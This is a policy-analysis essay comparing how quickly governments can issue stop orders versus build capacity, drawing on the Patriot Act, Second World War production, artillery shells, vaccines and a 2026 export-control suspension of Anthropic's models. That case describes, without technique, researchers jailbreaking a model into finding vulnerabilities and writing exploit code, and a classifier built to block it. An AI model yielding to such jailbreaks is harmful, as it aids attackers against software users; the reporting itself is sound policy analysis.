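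Skipping the usual steps may not have saved much time. The House and Senate normally settle their differences over a bill in a joint committee called a conference. The House leadership avoided one, and Leahy claimed that Congress would have finished a week earlier with a conference. He also complained that the administration had agreed with him on several key issues on 30 September and then backed out within two days. Leahy was a party to these disputes, so his estimate is not neutral. But the delays he describes came from negotiation, and more urgency might not have removed them.

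### What happened after the signature

The pen register changes could take effect almost as soon as the president signed them because agents already had the equipment, phone companies already kept the records, and judges already handled applications. The new law mainly changed how far an order reached.

Existing equipment also explains one of the fastest responses. On 11 September, FBI headquarters asked for security cards and card readers from the Regional Information Sharing Systems, a network that more than 5,700 federal, state and local police agencies used to exchange encrypted messages. Leahy told the Senate that federal agencies such as the FBI had no such capability of their own. The FBI could borrow the network's equipment within hours only because others had already spent years building the system.

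Provisions that needed new rules took longer to carry out. Much of the money-laundering part of the act could not operate until regulators had written detailed requirements for banks, and the Congressional Research Service expected its full effects to emerge only over time. As with the financial reforms of 2010, the decision stage ended when the president signed the act, but part of the building stage remained.

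Hiring staff was harder than writing rules. Within days of the attacks, the FBI's director advertised on national television for Arabic speakers because the bureau could not translate the material it was collecting. The act waived federal personnel rules to speed up hiring, but it also required the director to set security standards for the new translators. The waiver could not increase the number of Americans who spoke Arabic well and could pass a background check.

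The Canadian border is a similar case. The United States had about 300 border patrol agents there, the same number as ten years earlier, compared with more than 8,000 on the Mexican border. The act allowed the government to triple the staff in each northern state and spend $100 million on monitoring equipment. But Congress authorizes spending in one bill and provides the money in another, and Leahy could only say that he hoped the administration would pay for the increase in full. Recruitment on that scale therefore had to wait for a second decision, after which the government still had to find and train the recruits.

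Disagreement between agencies delayed other measures even in the first weeks. The administration proposed new regulations on dangerous biological agents, then withdrew them. Leahy believed the departments could not settle their differences. Letters containing anthrax were in the news at the time, so a lack of urgency can hardly explain the withdrawal.

### Screeners, driving licences and departures

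Congress ordered three longer projects in response to the same crisis, and they went very differently. Airport screening finished first. In November 2001 Congress gave the federal government one year to replace the private companies' screeners with its own employees, and the government met that deadline. One new agency did the hiring, and its staff could work at checkpoints that airports already had. The case shows that a crisis can shorten the building stage, at least when the main task is to recruit people for a job they can learn quickly. It is weaker evidence about jobs that take years of training, such as testing advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities.

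The REAL ID Act of 2005 set federal standards for the driving licences that Americans show at airports. States issue those licences, so the federal government could not carry out the law alone. Each state had to change its procedures and check its drivers' documents again, and some objected to the whole idea. Federal officials repeatedly postponed enforcement at airports. The slow part was getting dozens of governments to do similar work, and a larger federal agency would have helped only a little with that.

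Recording departures from the country ran into an equipment problem as well. The Patriot Act directed the Attorney General to develop a technical standard for confirming the identity of people applying for visas or trying to enter the United States. Using fingerprints or faces to confirm who has left is a separate task, which officials call biometric exit. Arriving passengers already stop at an inspection desk, but American airports had no equivalent desk for people leaving. The government therefore had to find space, devices and a workable procedure for busy departure gates, and it needed help from airports and airlines, which had reasons to avoid delays. Congress demanded such a system more than once, but these practical problems remained, and the system was unfinished for many years.

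The number of organisations and the need for equipment explain a good deal of the difference, but these projects also lost political support over time. Vermeule counts a law as emergency legislation only if it passes within a year of an attack, because fear and uncertainty fade. The history of the Patriot Act shows how quickly they faded after 2001. That year C. L. "Butch" Otter, an Idaho Republican, was the only member to argue against it on the House floor. Less than two years later the House voted overwhelmingly for his amendment to repeal part of it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Planned Sequel to Patriot Act Losing Audience* reported that the Justice Department might be retreating from plans to expand its powers further. The Act's temporary provisions were due to expire at the end of 2005, and Congress had to extend them several times to allow more time for bargaining. It eventually made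 most of them permanent, but far more slowly than it had passed the Act in 2001.

Fading urgency matters most for projects that need many more decisions after the law passes. Officials still have to approve each year's budget, settle disputes between agencies and decide whether to enforce a deadline that will inconvenience voters. They make most of these decisions when the emergency is no longer in the news, so an attack can speed up the vote on a law without speeding up the decisions that follow. Airport screening avoided much of this problem because its deadline fell within a year. A short deadline would have helped less with driving licences because the states still had to do the work.

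The water utilities in the earlier example are more like the driving licences. If each utility has its own managers, budget and control equipment, a law passed six weeks after an attack would still require a long series of separate projects, and some of the slowest would begin after the public had stopped paying attention.

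## Why orders to stop are faster than efforts to build

On the morning of the 11 September 2001 attacks, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs American air traffic control, ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land. Pilots already knew how to land, and controllers already had the radar, radios and authority to direct them, so the sky was almost empty within hours. The government took a year to replace the airport screeners because it had to find and train people.

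An order to stop needs legal authority, an identifiable party who can obey it, and a way to check whether they have. Where all three already exist, almost nothing has to be built, and the order can work as soon as that party receives it and switches something off. If the authority is missing, legislators have to create it first, which can take months.

Building capacity takes a series of steps, most of which depend on one another. An agency that wants to inspect AI systems must get approval for new posts, advertise them, check applicants' backgrounds and train the recruits. It also has to write specifications for computers and secure rooms, choose suppliers and wait for delivery. Then it has to test its inspection methods, because otherwise it can't tell whether a clean result means that a system is safe.

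The 2008 crisis included a stop order too. Days after Lehman Brothers failed, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, used emergency powers to ban short selling of many financial companies' shares. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less, and officials feared that this was driving the companies towards collapse. The ban took effect at once, before the Treasury had sent Congress its three-page bill. Yet financial shares went on falling over the following weeks. An order to stop may do little to reduce a danger, even if everyone obeys it, when the forbidden activity is not the main cause.

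In spring 2023 Italy's data-protection authority used existing European privacy law to order OpenAI to stop handling Italians' personal data through ChatGPT. OpenAI complied by blocking visitors from Italy, which it could do quickly because websites can estimate a visitor's country from their internet address. People who disguised their address could still use ChatGPT.

### Under seven hours in June 2026

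The clearest AI case so far began on 9 June 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was released to the public with safeguards that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners received it, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. A technique that bypasses a model's safeguards like this is called a jailbreak.

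Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with senior officials on Thursday 11 June (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody. They were off worldwide by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

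Lutnick could act within a day or so of the warning because he relied on a law that Congress had passed in 2018 to control exports of sensitive goods and technology. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by writing privately to a single company, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads its export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the letters don't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). Officials therefore skipped two of the slowest parts of an ordinary decision. They could also check compliance easily, since anyone who tried to use the models could see that they were gone.

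### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's stated concern was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carried a Reuters report. David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, said publicly that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. By his account, Amodei refused and the government issued the order reluctantly. An administration official said the government had singled out Anthropic because other models on the market did not exceed Mythos's capability level.

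Anthropic complied but disagreed with nearly all of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also said that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. The company argued that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would halt nearly all new releases if it became the general standard. It later reported that all eight other models it tried, including a small one of its own, could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5.

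The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Officials said they had spent hours asking the company to work with them. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Some critics suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon since early 2026 over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

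Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the comparison is specific, and officials had the same report and could have repeated the tests. It shows that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little. The safeguards might still have failed against the next one, and Anthropic itself expects that somebody will eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

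The government never published its evidence. Even the letter became public only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations, evidence that the capability was unique to these models, and the criteria for lifting the order. In July Kessler told the House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that other Commerce staff made such assessments, but he did not describe their findings. Reports that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak came from unnamed sources, and Anthropic said the White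 House had never raised the matter with it.

### Where a fast order fails

Anthropic could switch its models off because users reached them through servers that it or its business partners controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that nobody can practically contain such a model once it is out. No single party could then obey an order to stop. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the letter arrived. If Anthropic had published the weights, people around the world would have had ample time to copy them, and a response within hours would still have come too late. For open models, a stop order has to arrive before the release, so the government must recognise the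 danger from tests rather than wait for an incident.

An order also binds only those who have to obey the government that issues it. Anthropic found that several models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, which is made by a Chinese company. Lutnick could not have ordered that company to withdraw its model.

Fast orders tend to be broad unless someone has already built the means to target them. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded every aircraft in 2001 because it couldn't tell which ones hijackers might have boarded. Lutnick's order applied to foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no system for telling them apart. Limiting the cutoff to foreign nationals would have required a reliable check on nationality, which takes time to build.

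Some of the people who lost access were working on cyber defence. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that companies had been using Mythos to find vulnerabilities and test their defences. More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives signed a letter of protest. Rozenshtein adds that banning foreign employees' access could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

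A government that acts within a day must also rely on whatever evidence it has by then. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two tests it might apply. It could restrict a model only if the model adds substantially to what an adversary can already do, which is in effect the test Anthropic wanted. Or it could restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if adversaries can get that capability elsewhere. The broader test would cover nearly every advanced model. Hoefer still thinks critics underrate it, because a capability that has spread can't be taken back, and a government that waits for proof may be too late. That argument is strongest for open models. It is weaker for models that run on a company's own servers, because the developer can shut off access later, though that wouldn't undo any harm already done.

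Court review is one safeguard against orders based on thin evidence. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants the government to prove its case in court before it can shut down a model, with a faster procedure for imminent dangers. It accepts that strict protections would probably slow the response to a safety incident. Anthropic's position is fairly similar. It supports letting the government block unsafe releases but wants Congress to set out a fair and transparent process for doing so.

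The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review doubts that letting a foreigner put questions to a model counts as exporting it, because the user never receives the weights or the code. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible, but notes that the House felt it necessary in January to pass a bill extending export controls to remote access. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued over the order on 23 June. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit did not settle the question. The order worked within hours partly because Anthropic chose to obey first and argue afterwards. A company that went straight to court might have won a delay, though the threat of criminal penalties would have made that risky.

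### Lifting an order

Lifting the order took eighteen days, and Anthropic spent much of that time building a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests and blocks them. The company says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in exchange Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

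The government had people who could test the fix. Researchers at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the researchers thought so of the old ones too, it is hard to say how much safety the new classifier added. But the government had no agreed way to turn test results into a decision. Anthropic says that governments have no common standard for how severe a jailbreak must be before they act. Hoefer likewise finds no published rule that links particular findings to particular restrictions, and doubts that the agencies know enough about rival models to judge how much danger a new one adds.

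Officials can issue a stop order on a suspicion, but to lift it safely they need good evidence that the danger has passed. If they can't produce that evidence, they must either keep a costly ban in place or negotiate an end to it. The negotiations in June concerned two models from one company that was eager to cooperate. If several developers had been under orders at the same time, the same small group of testers would have had to examine all their models, and the wait for testing could have become the slowest part of the process.

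### Buying time to build

Defenders of stop orders have a good reply to much of this, which is that an order need not solve the problem by itself. It can hold the danger back while slower work catches up. That is true on one condition. If $P$ is the length of the pause, counted from the day of the order, and $B$ is the time still needed to finish building the protection and make it work, then the pause closes the gap only if

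$$P \geq B$$

In the example of the water utilities, a government working at crisis pace issues its order after two months. The engineers still need ten more months to finish their work, so the ban has to last that long. The developer had planned to release the system four months after the order, which means the ban delays the release by six months. If the government gave in and lifted the ban after seven months, the utilities would be exposed for three. A ban of eighteen days would achieve nothing, because it would end long before the planned release.

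The pause in June 2026 lasted long enough for Anthropic to build the piece of software it had to build. Earlier stop orders also ended after fairly modest changes.

| Order | Took effect | Lasted | What changed before it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace closure, 2001 | Within hours | Days | New security rules for airports and airlines |
| Short-selling ban, 2008 | At once | Weeks | Congress passed the bank rescue |
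| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | Within days | About a month | OpenAI added privacy information and an age check |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Under seven hours | 18 days | A new classifier and promises from Anthropic |

Four well-known cases can't show how long a ban could last. The United States, for example, has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but most of the burden falls on people abroad or in a few companies. Grounded passengers and cut-off customers, by contrast, complain at once, and nobody sees the disaster that a pause prevents. Pressure to lift the order is therefore likely to grow well before a ten-month building project ends, especially if competitors are free to release similar systems.

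An order to pause also doesn't start the utilities' repairs. The government would have to authorise those separately, preferably on the same day. The order can even slow the repairs if it takes away tools that defenders were using, as Stewart Gloster feared in June. Lutnick's exemption for approved organisations dealt with part of that problem, but it came two weeks after the order. A list of exempt defenders, drawn up in advance, could have taken effect at the same time as the order.

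## Industrial lead times in the Second World War

A government that orders a pause needs to know how far money and urgency can shorten the building work. The American war effort of 1940 to 1945 is about the most favourable historical test. Congress voted enormous sums, officials could decide which factories received scarce steel, and few politicians objected after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. Even so, the biggest programmes took roughly two to three years from decision to large-scale output.

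### From an order to a finished weapon

A manufacturer with an order for bombers first needs drawings that its own workers can follow. It then needs machines, a building to house them, people who can run them, and a steady supply of metal and parts. After that it can finish a first aircraft, but it usually needs many more months to fix problems on the production line and reach high volume. Some of these steps can overlap, although workers cannot cut engine parts before the cutting machines arrive. At Richmond, California, shipbuilders worked so fast that they finished some ships before the shipyard itself, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade*.

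Machine tools were the first serious bottleneck. These are powered machines, such as lathes, grinders and milling machines, that cut metal to an exact shape. The firms that made them were mostly small, and many had shrunk during the Depression. In 1940 and 1941 the builders of aircraft engines, tanks, guns and ships all wanted machine tools at once. To make more, the toolmakers needed skilled machinists, who took years to train, and more machine tools, which only toolmakers could supply. A large budget could get one factory its tools sooner, but it could not quickly increase the total supply. American output of machine tools peaked in 1942 and output of munitions about a year later, as one would expect if most factories had to wait for their equipment.

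Materials ran short as well. In July 1942 the Maritime Commission, which oversaw merchant shipping, cancelled a large shipbuilding contract with the boatbuilder Andrew Higgins for lack of steel. Naval Gazing (2021), a naval history blog, describes how Higgins blamed jealous rivals in the Northeast and enlisted senators and labour leaders to reverse the decision. Several congressional committees opened investigations. Despite this political pressure, Higgins got no steel, and the commission won because it could show that the shortage was real.

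### Bombers, ships and rubber

Ford broke ground in the spring of 1941 at Willow Run, west of Detroit, where it planned to build B-24 heavy bombers on an assembly line, much as it built cars. The plant was making some parts by September and held its dedication on 22 October, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a page by The Henry Ford, a Michigan museum. But the company that designed the B-24 fitted many parts by hand, so Ford's engineers had to redraw them for mass production. Ford also had to recruit and train a workforce that eventually exceeded 42,000. Airplanes Online's *B-24 Liberator bomber of World War II* dates the first complete Willow Run bomber to 1 October 1942, about a year after the dedication.

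High-volume production took longer still. By March 1944, almost three years after the groundbreaking, Ford was finishing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. The museum's *Interior of the Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant during Construction, 1941* gives a rate of 650 a month by the end of 1944, but this is hard to reconcile with its other totals. Ford built only 2,685 more bombers between September 1944 and May 1945, or a little over 300 a month, so 650 was probably the plant's capacity.

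Cargo ships came sooner. In September 1940, as German submarines were sinking dozens of British freighters, a group of British shipbuilders arrived in the United States with plans and authority to order sixty replacements. The Maritime Commission adapted their design into the Liberty ship, and the first one, the *Patrick Henry*, was launched on 27 September 1941. Thompson (1999), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, counts 2,699 Liberty ships from 16 yards over four years. But new ships came close to matching losses only in the summer of 1942, almost two years after the British order.

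One reason for the faster start was that the designers gave the Liberty ship an old-fashioned steam engine, partly because the makers of modern turbines and gears were already busy with naval orders. The ship was slow, but many more firms could build it. A government in a hurry can sometimes do the same by accepting a cruder remedy that existing means can produce.

Synthetic rubber had less of a head start. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all natural rubber, the one strategic material for which the United States had effectively no source of its own. *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* notes that many people had foreseen the danger. The country could have prepared by stockpiling rubber, growing guayule (a desert shrub that yields it) or building synthetic plants. The synthetic programme was still small when war came. The government then expanded it enormously, but the new plants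 did not supply rubber on a large scale until late 1943 and 1944.

Officials got through the interval by restricting use. They began rationing tyres within a month of Pearl Harbor, and in December 1942 they extended petrol rationing to the whole country, chiefly to save tyres. Petrol rationing lasted until August 1945, far longer than the grounding of aircraft in 2001 or the suspension of Anthropic's models in 2026. A public that accepts the need for a restriction can therefore tolerate it for long enough to build something, although it took a world war to produce that tolerance.

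| Programme | Start | First output | Large-scale output | Time from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Run bombers | Groundbreaking, spring 1941 | About October 1942 | One an hour by March 1944 | Nearly 3 years |
| Liberty ships | British order for the earlier design, September 1940 | First launch, September 1941 | New ships nearly matched losses by summer 1942 | Nearly 2 years |
| Synthetic rubber | Large programme, early 1942 | Small amounts in 1942 | Late 1943 and 1944 | About 2 years |

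The best-known shipyard figure, from the Richmond yard, is much shorter than any of these. In November 1942 the yard launched the *Robert E. Peary* 4 days, 15 hours and 29 minutes after laying its keel. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* calls such feats propaganda exercises. Workers had assembled large sections of the hull in advance, so the figure leaves out much of the work, as well as the years spent creating the yard. The Oregon yard is a better guide to fast routine work. It kept each ship on its building berth for about 17 days in mid-1943.

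### Learning starts with the first unit

Shipyards and aircraft plants became faster with practice. The engineer Theodore Wright published a formula for this pattern in 1936, based on aircraft:

$$\text{hours for unit } n = a \cdot n^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the number of hours for the first unit, and $b$ determines how quickly the hours fall. On an 80 percent curve, $b$ is about 0.32, and each doubling of total output cuts the hours for the latest unit by a fifth. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The first eight together take about 5,350 hours, compared with 8,000 if nobody learned anything.

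The learning-curve formula is based on the number of units built, and a factory waiting for machines has not built any. Ford could train people and practise making parts during 1941 and 1942, but for about a year and a half it had no complete Willow Run bomber to learn from. Crews replacing control equipment at water utilities would face the same limit. They would probably finish the hundredth utility much faster than the first, but they could not start getting faster until the first equipment arrived.

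Practice also explains less of the wartime speed than people usually think. In a typical Liberty yard, the average time a ship spent on its berth fell by 80 percent between the first round of ships and the tenth. An 80 percent learning curve, in which each doubling of output cuts the time per ship by 20 percent, would predict a fall of only about half. The rest need not have come from unusually quick learning, because workers increasingly built large sections elsewhere and lifted them into place. This shortened the time on the berth even if the ship took just as many hours of labour.

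The economist Peter Thompson tested the learning explanation with wartime records of investment and ship defects. In a 1997 draft on Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles, he found that more equipment per worker, lower ship quality, new production methods and fuller use of the yard together explained virtually all of the gain in output per worker. He measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to endanger its crew.

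The version Thompson published in 2001 is more cautious. It shows that estimates of learning change considerably once the new equipment figures are included, and that yards achieved part of the productivity gain by letting quality fall. This conclusion is safer and allows for some real learning. It also makes the wait for machines more important, because much of the apparent gain from practice came from investment in equipment. The fall in quality is a reason to distrust fast building where faults are hard to see. A yard could launch a ship with weak seams and record a success, and a hurried team could likewise declare a utility's new controls secure when they still have faults.

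### More output from less efficient factories

Alexander Field, an economic historian, goes further and argues that the war made American manufacturing less productive. His measure is total factor productivity, the output a sector gets from a given quantity of labour and capital. In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (Field 2023), he estimates that productivity fell by 3.7 percent a year between 1941 and 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year between 1941 and 1945. It was still lower in 1948 than in 1941.

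In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field mainly blames the sudden switch to new products. Firms that had spent years improving how they made cars or refrigerators had to start again with tanks and aircraft. Most of what they learned applied only to those products, and by the end of the war they were switching back to civilian goods. Hugh Rockoff, another economic historian, calls Field's argument persuasive and provocative in *Reflections on Alexander Field’s The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*. The argument contradicts a long tradition that treats wartime production as a series of miracles.

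The two views conflict less than they seem to. Field himself describes the mass production of ships and aircraft as extraordinary. A country can produce far more weapons by putting more people and machines to work, even if it uses them less efficiently. Individual plants can also improve while the whole sector does worse, and there is evidence that munitions plants already working near their limits raised their productivity most. Field's figures do rule out the idea that urgency made manufacturing in general more capable.

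When shipyards switched from Liberty ships to the faster Victory ships, some laid off workers temporarily while they rebuilt their berths, and the gains from repetition stopped. If even a switch from one cargo ship to another was that disruptive, a crash programme against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably do little to speed up a government's later preparations for AI-enabled biological attacks.

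### How much began before Pearl Harbor

Pearl Harbor sped up the mobilisation of American industry. Before the attack in December 1941, carmakers had been reluctant to give up a booming market, and officials had hesitated to force them. Within about two months of the attack, the government had stopped production of civilian cars, which freed factories, workers and steel for the war. American munitions output had reached its peak by late 1943, two years after the attack.

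But the preparation had started much earlier. In May 1940, when Germany invaded France, the United States had only 54 heavy bombers, according to a count quoted by Warfare History Network. That month President Roosevelt, who remembered how slowly the country had armed itself in the First World War, called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. In July Congress voted for a huge expansion of the navy. Britain and France were already placing large orders for American aircraft, engines and machine tools, which gave firms money and a reason to expand. By the time Japan attacked, Ford had dedicated Willow Run and the first Liberty ship was afloat.

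Counting from May 1940, output took about three and a half years to reach its peak. Popular accounts start at Pearl Harbor and so leave out about nineteen months of work. By contrast, the government left most of its rubber programme until after the attack. The programme then had money, scientists and complete political support, but large-scale supply still took about two years. If Roosevelt had also waited until December 1941 to order ships and bombers, many of them would presumably have arrived in 1943 or 1944, though he could perhaps have pushed the work faster.

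### Missiles and artillery shells since 2022

Governments have tried something similar on a smaller scale since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Because they did not convert civilian factories, their effort is a weaker test of the minimum time needed to build things than the Second World War. But it more closely resembles a crisis in which ordinary life mostly continues, as it probably would after an AI incident.

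American officials wrote the contracts quickly. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, reports that the Pentagon received money for new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles on 1 May 2022 and placed the order within 20 days. But the Pentagon had not bought a Stinger for itself in 18 years. Suppliers no longer made several components, so engineers had to redesign them, and most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. The Pentagon and the manufacturer expected no deliveries before mid-2026.

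Loidolt compares four missiles and concludes that orders placed before the crisis explain which ones manufacturers could speed up. Output of the Patriot PAC-3 MSE, an advanced air-defence missile, doubled between 2022 and 2024. Output of the simpler Javelin rose by only 14 percent, because its production lines had been barely active before the invasion of Ukraine. Loidolt acknowledges that his sample is small and not random, but his explanation fits the history of Liberty ships and rubber rather well.

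US production of 155 mm artillery shells was still below the Pentagon's goal in March 2026, although shells ought to be easier to make. A shell is a steel body filled with explosive, and armies have used unguided ones since before the Second World War. The US Army was producing about 14,000 a month in 2022, and the Pentagon raised its goal to 100,000 a month by 2025, as Defense Daily's *DoD On Track To Build 100,000 155mm Artillery Rounds Per Month* reported. The Army had spent $4.5 billion on production by September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). Output in March 2026 was 36,000 a month, according to a July report by the Pentagon's Inspector General, quoted in Altman (2026), *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts*.

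The Inspector General identified production of the steel shell bodies as the limiting factor (Army Times, 2026). *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (Breaking Defense, 2026) gives monthly figures showing the progress of each of the four plants.

| Plant | Planned | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mesquite, Texas (new) | 30,000 | 0 |
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | About 10,000 |
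| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |

The Army let its contractor at Mesquite, General Dynamics, adapt machines designed for an older shell, because they were available and officials expected this to be faster than buying new ones. The officials knew the method was unproven and described it as high risk and high reward. The company was missing milestones within seven months of the contract. The plant opened in May 2024. By August 2025, when the Army halted work on two of the plant's three lines, General Dynamics had missed eight deadlines, according to ProPublica. The Army had spent $469 million, and the factory had not made one acceptable shell body. General Dynamics is now replacing the equipment with its own money.

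Officials were slow to recognize how late the programme would be. In June 2025 they said that output had reached 40,000 shells a month and that they expected to miss the target by only a few months (Defense One, *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year*, 2025). A month later, Minadeo reported in *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025) that output had been stuck at 40,000 for nearly a year. The Army now expects to be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, but that will not help much without enough steel bodies. The Army does not expect some of the capacity meant to replace Mesquite's lost output until December 2028, almost seven years after the invasion.

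Europe has done better than the United States. The European Union's industry could make only 300,000 to 400,000 shells a year at the start of the war in Ukraine, and the EU then failed to deliver a promised million to Ukraine within a year, according to Radio Svoboda's *НАТО наростить виробництво артилерійських снарядів до 4 мільйонів на рік*. By February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner put production at over two million a year, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (2026). El Español's *Los países europeos de la OTAN han quintuplicado su capacidad de fabricación* (2026) reports an estimate by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that the capacity of NATO's European members has grown fivefold since 2022. The American record therefore reflects one bad factory project as much as the time inherently needed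 to expand shell production, though even the European increase took about four years.

The German company Rheinmetall built its shell plant at Unterlüß, one of Europe's fastest projects, in 15 months and opened it in August 2025. It expected to make 140,000 shells there in 2026 and to reach the full rate of 350,000 a year only in 2027, according to UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026). That is roughly three years from the start of construction to full output, about as long as Ford needed at Willow Run.

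Rheinmetall has since cut its company-wide plan from 1.5 million shells a year to about one million, as Großwald's *Signal No. 199 · Rheinmetall’s shell plan* (2026) reported in November. France still plans to raise production from 60,000 shells a year to 150,000 in 2029. But only one French firm can make the hollow steel bodies, and it went into receivership in October 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026). The government placed its order for the expansion seventeen days later, while still looking for someone to take over the firm.

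## Operation Warp Speed and paying to run steps in parallel

The American vaccine programme of 2020 reached a usable product much faster than the wartime bomber plants or the recent shell factories. The government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, just under seven months later. Most of the speed came from doing several steps at once, and the government made this possible by paying for work that might turn out to be useless. Some steps still took almost as long as they would have without the programme.

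### How overlapping steps saves time

Suppose a vaccine needs 12 months of trials and a factory that takes 12 months to build. A cautious company waits for the trial results before it builds, so the first doses appear after 24 months. But the trials and the construction don't physically depend on each other, so the company could start both on the same day and have the first doses after 12 months. If the trials fail, it may be left with a factory it can't use.

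Once the two steps overlap, finishing the factory in six months doesn't shorten the wait, because the trials still take a year. A minor step can also cause a delay if nobody starts it in time. Training people to give the injections might take three months, which adds nothing to the total if it happens during the trials but makes the wait 15 months if it starts only when they end.

Companies normally develop vaccines one step at a time, even though this takes longer. Two companies told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that working in sequence is partly a way to limit losses, because each phase is expensive and its results show whether the next is worth paying for (*Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). Clinical trials and approval of a vaccine have historically taken about ten years, and only about 16 percent of candidates have reached the market,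 according to *Enabling accelerated timelines for COVID-19 vaccine development and authorisation* (2022).

Whether the gamble pays depends on the value of the time saved. Let $p$ be the chance that the vaccine works, $C$ the cost of a factory that is useless without it, $T$ the months saved by building early and $V$ the value of having the vaccine a month sooner. Building early is worthwhile if

$$p \cdot V \cdot T > (1-p) \cdot C$$

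The left side is the expected benefit, and the right side is the expected waste. For a $1.2 billion factory, a 50 percent chance of success and a saving of 12 months, each month saved has to be worth at least $100 million. *Preparing for a Pandemic* (Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, 2021) puts the loss of world output from Covid-19 at about $500 billion a month. A government could therefore justify building factories even for unlikely vaccine candidates, but a company could not, because it would receive only a small part of that benefit in sales. *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) concludes that firms are unlikely to build as much capacity as society needs, or to build it as quickly.

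### Backing several candidates

At-risk spending on a single vaccine would still leave an even chance of having nothing at the end. A buyer can improve the odds by backing several candidates. If each of $n$ candidates has a chance $p$ of working, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

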